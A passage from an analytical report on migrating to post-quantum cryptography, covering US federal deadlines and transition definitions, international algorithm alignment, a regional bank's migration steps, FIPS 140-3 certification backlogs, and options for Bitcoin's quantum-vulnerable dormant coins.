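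Most of these bodies give encryption and authentication the same deadline. The United States sets separate deadlines, which fits current technology better because post-quantum encryption is widely available but post-quantum certificates aren't.

### How much the new estimates moved the dates

It is hard to show that the March papers caused any government to change a date. The White House order refers to the threat from large-scale quantum computers in general terms, without naming either paper or estimating when such a machine will arrive. Describing the threat, Vought writes only that steady advances "may yield a CRQC in the coming decade", which he could have written in 2024, before either paper appeared.

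Goldberg and Voci write that research by Google and Oratomic has brought Q-Day closer, and that this makes the order especially important. They also take the 2031 deadline for authentication as a sign that the US government sees a "non-negligible chance" of a CRQC around that time. This is a reasonable inference, but the government could also have chosen that date for its most sensitive systems as a precaution, even if it thought a CRQC very unlikely by then.

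The administration had other reasons to act in June. A 2022 law already required OMB to tell agencies how to plan their migration, so some kind of memorandum was due even without the papers. On the same day as the cryptography order, the president signed another to speed up the development of quantum technology. The administration may have wanted to present its support for quantum computers alongside its preparations for them. The papers probably helped the case for the 2030 deadline, but the public documents don't show how much.

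The 2035 deadline for ordinary systems looks the hardest to defend. Under Justin Drake's forecast of even odds by 2032, an agency that finishes in 2035 is more likely than not to be late. The sceptical forecast used earlier gives a 10% chance by the end of 2034, so the risk for that agency would be a little over 10%. Either risk could be acceptable for a system that publishes weather data, but not for one that controls who can log in to the rest of the network. Vought's memorandum lets agencies move such a system into the priority group, but whether they do depends on whether they recognise it in their inventories.

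### What counts as a completed transition

The executive order requires agencies to "transition" their systems but doesn't define the word. Goldberg and Voci point out that it could mean that a system supports the new algorithms, prefers them, or no longer accepts the old ones.

Suppose an agency has 100 servers. All support ML-KEM, 80 use it whenever the other side offers it, and 10 reject any connection without it. The agency could accurately report that it had transitioned 100%, 80% or 10% of its servers, depending on the definition, and would naturally prefer to report 100%.

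Goldberg and Voci want OMB to count only systems that refuse the old cryptography, because of the risk of downgrade attacks. In his memorandum, Vought tells agencies to make sure they *can* configure devices to use only acceptable algorithms, but he doesn't set a date for doing so. NIST's ban after 2035 is the closest thing to a final date for switching off classical cryptography in civilian systems.

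A strict definition would be hard to apply to public websites. About 27% of human traffic to Cloudflare lacked post-quantum encryption in early December. If visitors to a tax office's website are similar, refusing classical connections today would shut out more than a quarter of them, including people with old phones who may have no other way to file. If the site keeps accepting those connections, traffic from old devices can be recorded now and decrypted later, but hybrid key exchange still protects visitors with newer browsers.

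An agency has much less excuse with its internal systems, because it chooses the software at both ends. It can require post-quantum encryption as soon as it has upgraded the last device, and exempt only equipment it has listed for replacement.

The definition matters more for the 2031 deadline than for the 2030 one. A server that prefers post-quantum encryption but still allows classical encryption already protects most of its traffic, whereas a post-quantum certificate adds little protection while visitors still accept classical ones. An agency could install ML-DSA certificates on every priority system by the end of 2031, report complete success, and be hardly better protected against a CRQC than before. OMB could prevent this by asking agencies to report separately how many systems support post-quantum signatures and how many reject classical ones.

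A related disagreement is about where to start. OMB and the NSA begin with an inventory. CISA, with help from NIST, has until 19 March 2027 to publish guidance on the minimum contents of a cryptographic bill of materials, which lists the cryptography in a product. Goldberg and Voci think such lists are useful but shouldn't delay other work, because a complete list can take a whole purchasing cycle and be out of date by the time it's finished. Such a list also leaves out systems that should use encryption but don't. They would first identify the systems that would do the most harm if broken, and would protect traffic on the public internet without waiting for that work to finish.

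This is good advice for encryption, since a post-quantum tunnel can protect traffic in bulk. It works less well for signatures, where one overlooked key can let an attacker in. The federal timetable allows both approaches, and doesn't require an agency to finish its inventory before turning on the hybrid for its websites.

### The risk of different national algorithms

A connection between two countries works only if both ends support the same algorithm. Goldberg and Voci fear that governments will require different ones. Each additional algorithm a system accepts would give an attacker another place to look for weaknesses, and incompatible products could delay the migration, as they did with IPsec.

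The executive order tries to prevent this by instructing the State Department to encourage foreign governments and industry groups to adopt NIST's algorithms. The technical case for this policy is good. European cryptographers did much of the work on ML-KEM, and NIST's earlier competitions selected a Belgian design for AES and a design by a Belgian and Italian team for the hash function SHA-3. Goldberg and Voci conclude that the results belong to cryptographers worldwide, even though an American agency organised the work.

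Other governments may still hesitate to depend on an American standards body, especially since NIST works closely with the National Security Agency, which breaks codes. China has gone furthest in preparing an alternative. In February 2025 its institute for commercial cryptography standards invited researchers to propose new post-quantum algorithms for a Chinese standard. If China later made those algorithms compulsory, a bank with branches in Shanghai and New York would need to support both the Chinese and American algorithms, and so would its software suppliers.

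The differences among American allies are fairly small and mainly concern key sizes and hybrids. GSMA lists NIST's algorithms as the ones under consideration in Australia and Belgium. A vendor can meet most of these preferences with the IETF's hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024, now that the NSA also accepts that specification in its advisory.

Testing could divide the market even if the algorithms are the same. A product that passes the American tests may need separate approval in Europe, so the vendor would spend time and money without making the cryptography stronger. Goldberg and Voci therefore want allied governments to agree on algorithms and dates and to recognise each other's approved products.

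Complete uniformity is also risky, since one discovery about structured lattices could weaken every country's systems at once. Some variety is therefore useful, and a country can recommend a backup algorithm and still connect to its neighbours' systems as long as its own continue to accept the common algorithm. If a government forbids the common algorithm, however, two secure systems may be unable to connect at all, or their owners may keep RSA and elliptic curves enabled because the systems share no other methods.

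## What businesses have to change

Most businesses write hardly any cryptography themselves. They buy it inside servers, routers, phones and business software, so ordinary updates will handle a good part of the migration. Businesses have to do the rest themselves. A regional bank with a website, a mobile app, a few dozen branches and several thousand card terminals in local shops faces most kinds of this work.

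Few companies have publicly described a whole migration. Meta (2026) describes one that runs from risk assessment and an inventory to deployment and guardrails. It also proposes "PQC Migration Levels" to help teams manage their different uses of cryptography. According to InfoQ's *Meta's Approach to Migrating their Systems to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Meta's migration will take multiple years. A bank has far less to change than Meta but controls less of its own software.

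### A regional bank, system by system

The times in this table are rough estimates, based on which products were available in late 2026 and how often companies replace equipment:

| System | What a supplier's update solves | What the bank has to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | Encryption between visitors and the hosting company | Update its own servers and test them | Weeks to months, with certificates from 2027 |
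| VPN and remote access | Key agreement, if the equipment can take the update | Update both ends and delete old login keys | Months, or years for old routers |
| Suppliers' software | Everything inside the product | Get dates and put them in contracts | One contract cycle |
| Internal certificates | Support for ML-DSA | Set up a new authority and replace every certificate | One to three years |
| Code signing | New signing tools | Change keys and make computers reject the old ones | One to three years |
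| Card terminals | Little so far | Buy suitable replacements | Five to seven years or more |
| Archives | New key-management software | Re-encrypt keys and delete old copies | Months to years |

The public website comes first because its traffic is the easiest to record and the fix is cheap. If the bank uses a company such as Cloudflare, the bank mainly has to protect the connection from that company to its own servers, which need TLS 1.3 and a recent cryptographic library. This may take an afternoon on a modern server, but if there is an old load balancer in front of it, the bank may have to buy a new one.

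Progress on the VPNs that link branches and home workers depends on the equipment. Goldberg and Voci report that CISA still lists routers, firewalls, e-mail servers and databases as products where post-quantum cryptography isn't widely available. If a branch router has no update, the bank can put a newer device in front of it and send all the branch's traffic through a post-quantum tunnel.

Suppliers' products are harder to deal with because the bank can't see inside them. Hurst (2026) explains in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that a manufacturer may have built its own copy of OpenSSL into a program, in which case updating the server's copy doesn't affect that program. One program can also contain several copies that do different jobs, and only the manufacturer can say which copy does what.

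The bank therefore has to ask every important supplier when it will move to post-quantum cryptography. Goldberg and Voci recommend that every technology purchase require post-quantum encryption by default, at no extra cost, and a roadmap for authentication. A regional bank has little power over a large supplier except when a contract is up for renewal. If it signs a five-year contract in early 2027 without these requirements, it may have to wait until early 2032 for another chance to add them.

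Some suppliers will be slow. In *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* (Poireault, 2026), Thibaud Ecarot of the University of Sherbrooke says IT vendors still have very little incentive to promote quantum-safe products. The consultant Gregory Carpenter accuses several large organisations of "quantum signalling" in place of real deployment. The bank can therefore rely more on a dated commitment in a contract than on a page on a supplier's website.

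The bank can change its internal certificates before its public ones, because it controls both ends of those connections. But MITRE, a US research organisation, found that vendors were shipping post-quantum key exchange while signatures, which certificates need, lagged behind (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). Suppose the bank has 5,000 internal certificates and an engineer needs half an hour to replace each one. Replacing them all would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time, and the bank would have to repeat the work if it later changed algorithms. Software that issues and renews certificates automatically would remove most of that work, so it makes sense to automate first, even before post-quantum certificates are available.

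Code signing involves fewer keys. For its mobile app, the bank can use only signatures that phones and app stores accept. For programs it writes for its staff, it needs a new signing key and has to make every staff computer reject the old one.

The card terminals show what happens when no update exists. Europol's *Prioritising post-quantum cryptography migration activities in financial services* (2026), which specialists from banks including Santander and Citi helped to write, scores each use of public-key cryptography from 1 to 3 on three counts: how long the data stays sensitive, how exposed it is and how much harm a compromise would do. The risk score is the average, rounded to a whole number. For offline card payments, in which the terminal checks a card's signature without contacting the bank, it is

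(3 + 3 + 1) / 3 ≈ 2

The last figure is low because a forger could only make fake cards for offline payments, and most payments are online. The same method scores migration time on product availability, cost and dependence on other organisations, and terminals get the maximum of 3 on each. Merchants usually own or lease their terminals and replace them every five to seven years, and EMVCo, which writes the card specifications, had published no plan for post-quantum cryptography when Europol's guide appeared. The bank can't buy a fully ready terminal, but it can ask for one with enough memory and processing power for a later update, and it can require more payments to go online.

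Archives are mostly easier to protect than recorded traffic. If the bank encrypted its old files with AES, it can leave them as they are. The weak point is the AES key, which many systems protect with an RSA key. Where they do, the bank has to encrypt the AES keys again with a post-quantum method, which is quick, and destroy the old encrypted copies of the keys, which is slow if they are on backup tapes in a warehouse. Deleting records the bank no longer needs is cheaper than either step.

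After Q-Day, somebody could forge a customer's digital signature on a loan agreement and backdate it to 2024. A bank that relies on digital signatures as evidence should therefore add post-quantum timestamps to the signed documents in its archive while the old signatures can still be trusted.

### Where to begin

Most official guidance starts with an inventory of the cryptography a business uses. The G7 repeated that advice in September and put high-risk systems next, according to eSecurity Planet's *G7 Urges Organizations to Start Post-Quantum Migration Now* (2026).

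Businesses need an inventory because they can't replace keys they don't know about, and many organisations know very little about the cryptography they use. FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that specialists on a panel in May said many US agencies can't say with confidence what cryptography protects their systems. Kerner (2026), in *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change*, finds the same difficulty in old systems and in those that vendors control. An inventory would also help in an emergency. If the AI laboratories' undisclosed findings turn out to concern P-256, a bank with a complete inventory could identify the affected systems in a day.

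Cloudflare's Goldberg and Voci propose a "quantum impact inventory" instead. For each system, the organisation asks:

1. How much harm would follow if somebody broke into the system or read its data?
2. How likely is that?
3. What would reduce the risk: a replacement, a software update, a tunnel, or disconnecting the system from the internet?
4. How feasible is each option, and what else has to change first?

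They object to the full list because it takes time and records keys without their purpose. The key for the staff canteen's payment system and the key that authorises transfers between banks could both appear as "RSA-2048". Cloudflare sells the kind of tunnel that lets a customer act before making a list, so its advice suits its business. But in *The Road to Post-Quantum Readiness Part 2 of 2* (2026), the security consultancy NVISO also prefers a risk-driven start to what it calls the inventory-first model.

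Europol's guide asks a bank to list its business uses of public-key cryptography, such as card payments or the public website, rather than every algorithm in every product. A regional bank might have a few hundred such uses but tens of thousands of keys, so staff could finish the list of uses in weeks and then add technical detail where it matters.

The guide's average score can understate serious harm, though. A key that authorises transfers on the bank's own network might get 1 for the life of the data, 1 for exposure and 3 for harm. The average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, the same as for offline card fraud, although forged transfers could ruin the bank. For signing keys, the bank should assess harm separately.

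The bank can turn on post-quantum encryption for its website without a list of its keys, so on balance Cloudflare is right about the first year. But the official guidance is right about the final year, when the bank will need that list to switch off the old algorithms safely. Without it, the bank will learn about forgotten systems only when they stop working.

### The shortage of certified products

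FIPS 140-3, the current version of the federal tests, applies to cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts and signs data. Many contractors and other regulated businesses have to use certified modules, as federal agencies do. Browsers and websites could adopt ML-KEM as soon as the software was ready, but these businesses have to wait until a module that includes it is certified.

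Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute counted only 16 certified post-quantum implementations in September 2026, using figures from the consultancy SITG-Consulting. Hurst found 23 in December among 854 FIPS 140-3 records:

| Type of module | Covers ML-DSA | Covers ML-KEM only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Hardware security modules | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 9 | 23 |

The two counts may use different rules, so the rise from 16 to 23 is uncertain. But six of the eight software certificates that cover ML-DSA date from November, which makes Dalton's remark that the pipeline "is showing no signs of accelerating" look too pessimistic. Still, by either count, fewer than 3% of active modules are post-quantum, since NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page lists over 1,000 of all kinds.

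Certification is slow because an accredited laboratory tests each module and NIST's programme then reviews the laboratory's work. At one point before September 2026, a module could wait nearly two years for that review to begin, according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*. OpenSSL released ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025 and got its certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. A bank that buys a product built on OpenSSL must then wait for the manufacturer to adopt the certified version and test it.

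Other products are still waiting for validation. According to NIST's *Modules in Process List*, one family of Cisco routers has been at the same stage since January 2026, and the laboratory still has to resolve comments. A post-quantum library from Code Siren has been due for resubmission since July.

Businesses also faced an older deadline on 21 September 2026, when all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to "historical" status. MSSP Alert's *The FIPS 140-2 deadline is coming* explains that installed modules keep running, but a buyer can no longer cite those certificates to show that a new purchase meets the rules. A company that now replaces such a module with one that lacks post-quantum algorithms may have to replace it again before 2030.

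Hardware security modules matter most for the bank's signing keys. All six certified modules support ML-DSA, and they probably include Crypto4A's QASM. The Quantum Space's *The quantum industry’s boring bits are spreading to security* (2026) reported QASM's validation in August. Six modules are enough for a bank to get competing bids, unless its existing software works with only one manufacturer's devices.

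June's executive order requires NIST to speed up its validation programme. Goldberg and Voci want NIST to copy the government's cloud-security scheme, which lets customers use an updated module before final validation. This carries some risk, because testing is meant to catch faulty implementations, but customers who wait must often keep running an algorithm that a CRQC will break. France is using certification to press vendors to adopt quantum-safe encryption. From 2027 its cybersecurity agency will stop vetting products that lack it, Poireault reports. The agency currently qualifies about 90 products.

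### Equipment that lasts for decades

Sharon Goldberg told Help Net Security that cars, utilities, satellites and consumer electronics are the sectors most exposed by systems that are hard to update or replace. Power grids and water plants use encryption so that only authorised commands reach their machines. Manufacturers often built that encryption permanently into the device, and replacing the equipment can take years and cost millions of dollars, according to FDD's *Threat Beat* (2026).

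Suppose a utility's controllers last 20 years, so it replaces 5% of them each year. If it buys only post-quantum controllers from the start of 2027, 80% of its controllers will still be old at the end of 2030. To replace them all by then, it would have to go five times as fast. Few utilities could pay for that or find enough engineers.

Goldberg suggests sending old equipment's traffic through quantum-safe tunnels. This protects commands as they cross a network. It doesn't help if an attacker gets inside the tunnel, or if a controller accepts any firmware with a valid signature from the old algorithm. An operator can reduce the firmware risk by disabling remote updates and sending technicians instead, but this delays ordinary security fixes and isn't possible for satellites.

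### How ready companies say they are

Several surveys in 2026 asked companies about their progress. The organisations behind them all sell related products or advice:

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sectigo | Certificates | 38% report a full quantum assessment, 4% have fully automated certificate management |
| PwC | Consulting | 21% are implementing quantum-resistant measures |
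| Axiad | Identity security | Nearly half have nobody leading the migration |

Sectigo's 38% is up from 14% a year earlier, but Ivezic (2026) notes in *State of Crypto Agility 2026* that the earlier figure came from a different sample, so the increase is weak evidence of progress. Townsend (2026) presents PwC's figure in *Enterprises Struggle to Prepare for AI and Quantum Threats, PwC Says* as a sign that companies are struggling to prepare. The Axiad result is the most concrete, because a company either has a migration lead or doesn't. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* that testing and visibility also lag behind companies' confidence. US agencies, by contrast, had to name a migration lead by July.

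Outside measurements don't suggest that these surveys overstate the problem, although vendors benefit from results that worry customers. In Bitsight's scan, only about 17% of technology companies had at least one web server with post-quantum encryption. Goldberg puts governments, banks and telecommunications companies ahead of healthcare, technology and consumer businesses.

Banks have more guidance than binding requirements. The G7's group of financial cyber experts published a roadmap in January, but it sets no regulatory expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). It does recognise how heavily banks depend on technology suppliers. FS-ISAC (2025), the financial sector's security network, had already called for a global timeline, which makes sense because a payment often crosses several banks and borders. If one bank is ready in 2028 and its partner in 2034, payments between them stay on the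 old cryptography until 2034.

### The price of moving too fast or too slowly

Migrating too quickly can break working systems. Cloudflare had an outage in June despite its unusual expertise and weeks of testing, and a regional bank doesn't have Cloudflare's staff or practice. Dalton's warning about installing algorithms on equipment that can't handle them applies especially to banks, where a failed update can stop people from paying for food.

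Replacing hardware too early also wastes money. Suppose the bank supplies 4,000 terminals that cost $300 each and last six years. Replacing them all after three years wastes half their value, or $600,000, and the new ones might need replacing again once EMVCo publishes a specification. If the bank instead replaces each terminal on its normal date and pays $15 more for spare capacity to handle a later update, the extra cost is $60,000. These prices are invented, but the difference would be large at any realistic prices.

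The longer the bank delays, the more traffic it sends under classical encryption, and it can't protect that traffic afterwards. Contracts signed and equipment bought without post-quantum requirements tie the bank to old cryptography for years. If it waits until 2029, it will probably compete for engineers, laboratories and certified devices with every federal contractor trying to meet the 2030 deadline.

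The bank should time each step by how easily it can be undone, rather than set a single deadline for everything. An administrator can turn the hybrid off in minutes, so the bank has little reason to delay turning it on. Contract conditions cost almost nothing to add. The bank should buy hardware on its normal schedule but refuse anything that can't change algorithms. Switching off the old algorithms is the step most likely to cause an outage, so it should come last, after the bank has spent some months recording which connections still use them.

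### Cryptocurrencies and the coins nobody can move

Babbush and colleagues devote much of their March paper to cryptocurrencies because Bitcoin has no operator who could respond as a bank can, by ordering staff to migrate, freezing a suspicious payment or reissuing a stolen card. Anyone who can sign with a coin's private key can spend it, and the network cannot reverse a theft.

Bitcoin usually hides a public key behind a hash, which protects the key from a CRQC until the owner spends the coins. People who reuse an address lose that protection. An early type of Bitcoin script, pay-to-public-key (P2PK), never had it because it puts the public key itself on the ledger. P2PK scripts hold about 1.7 million bitcoin, most of which haven't moved since 2009. About a million of them are in accounts attributed to Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto.

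Counting other script types, about 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoin have been dormant for at least five years. That is 11% of the 21 million that can ever exist.

Ethereum is vulnerable in a different way because an account's public key becomes visible with its first transaction, and older accounts can't change keys. Stablecoins, tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, often depend on a few administrators' keys that can create new coins. But a stablecoin's operator can leave a blockchain that migrates too slowly. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, stopped creating it on the TRON blockchain in February 2024 and gave holders a year to move.

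Owners who still have their keys can migrate once their blockchain supports post-quantum signatures. The Quantum Resistant Ledger blockchain has used them since 2018, and Algorand carried out its first post-quantum transaction in 2025. For Bitcoin, the obstacles are the size of the signatures and the difficulty of agreeing on changes. Algorand's post-quantum signatures take about 1,280 bytes, compared with 64 to 73 for Bitcoin's current ones, so fewer payments would fit in each block. Larger blocks would solve that, but a dispute over block size split Bitcoin in 2017. Once Bitcoin adopted the new signatures, moving everyone's coins would take several months even if the network processed nothing else.

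None of this helps with lost keys. Only the holder of a private key can move a coin to a new address, so coins whose keys are gone will stay where they are until somebody with a CRQC takes them. Babbush and colleagues discuss four options for the Bitcoin community:

| Option | What happens to the old coins | Main advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Nothing | The first owners of a CRQC take them | Nobody changes the rules of ownership | Sudden sales could depress the price |
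| Burn | Nobody can spend them after a set date | Thieves get nothing | Owners who miss the date lose their money |
| Hourglass | The network limits how many can move, for example to one per block | No confiscation and a slower effect on the price | Thieves still get them |
| Bad Sidechain | CRQC owners send them to a separate ledger that looks for the true owners | Some owners get their coins back | Very complicated to build and govern |

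The last option, which Google proposed, relies on evidence that a quantum computer can't produce, such as the list of words from which many owners generated their keys. It would help people who missed the deadline more than it would help with Satoshi's coins, whose owner may be dead.

An informal poll at a 2025 meeting in San Francisco found roughly equal support for the first three options. Burn and Hourglass would only tighten the existing rules, which is technically the easier kind of change, but they still need broad agreement. Large holders fear the price will fall, while miners might welcome the fees from people competing to move old coins.

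A government could forbid miners in its own country to process the coins, but it couldn't force the coins' destruction, because miners elsewhere would carry on processing them. Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments make "digital salvage" legal and regulate it like the recovery of sunken treasure, since a ban would leave the coins to criminals and hostile states. They also think governments could recommend that the community burn the coins first. Google is trying to build large quantum computers, so it could benefit from a legal right to salvage, though burning the coins would leave it nothing to collect.

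The dispute over lost coins shouldn't delay protection for everyone else, because Bitcoin's developers can add post-quantum signatures without deciding what happens to Satoshi's coins. In the meantime, owners can move their coins to a fresh address and use it only once. That would protect the coins from a slow-clock quantum computer, but a fast-clock one might still break the key in the minutes between sending a payment and the network recording it.
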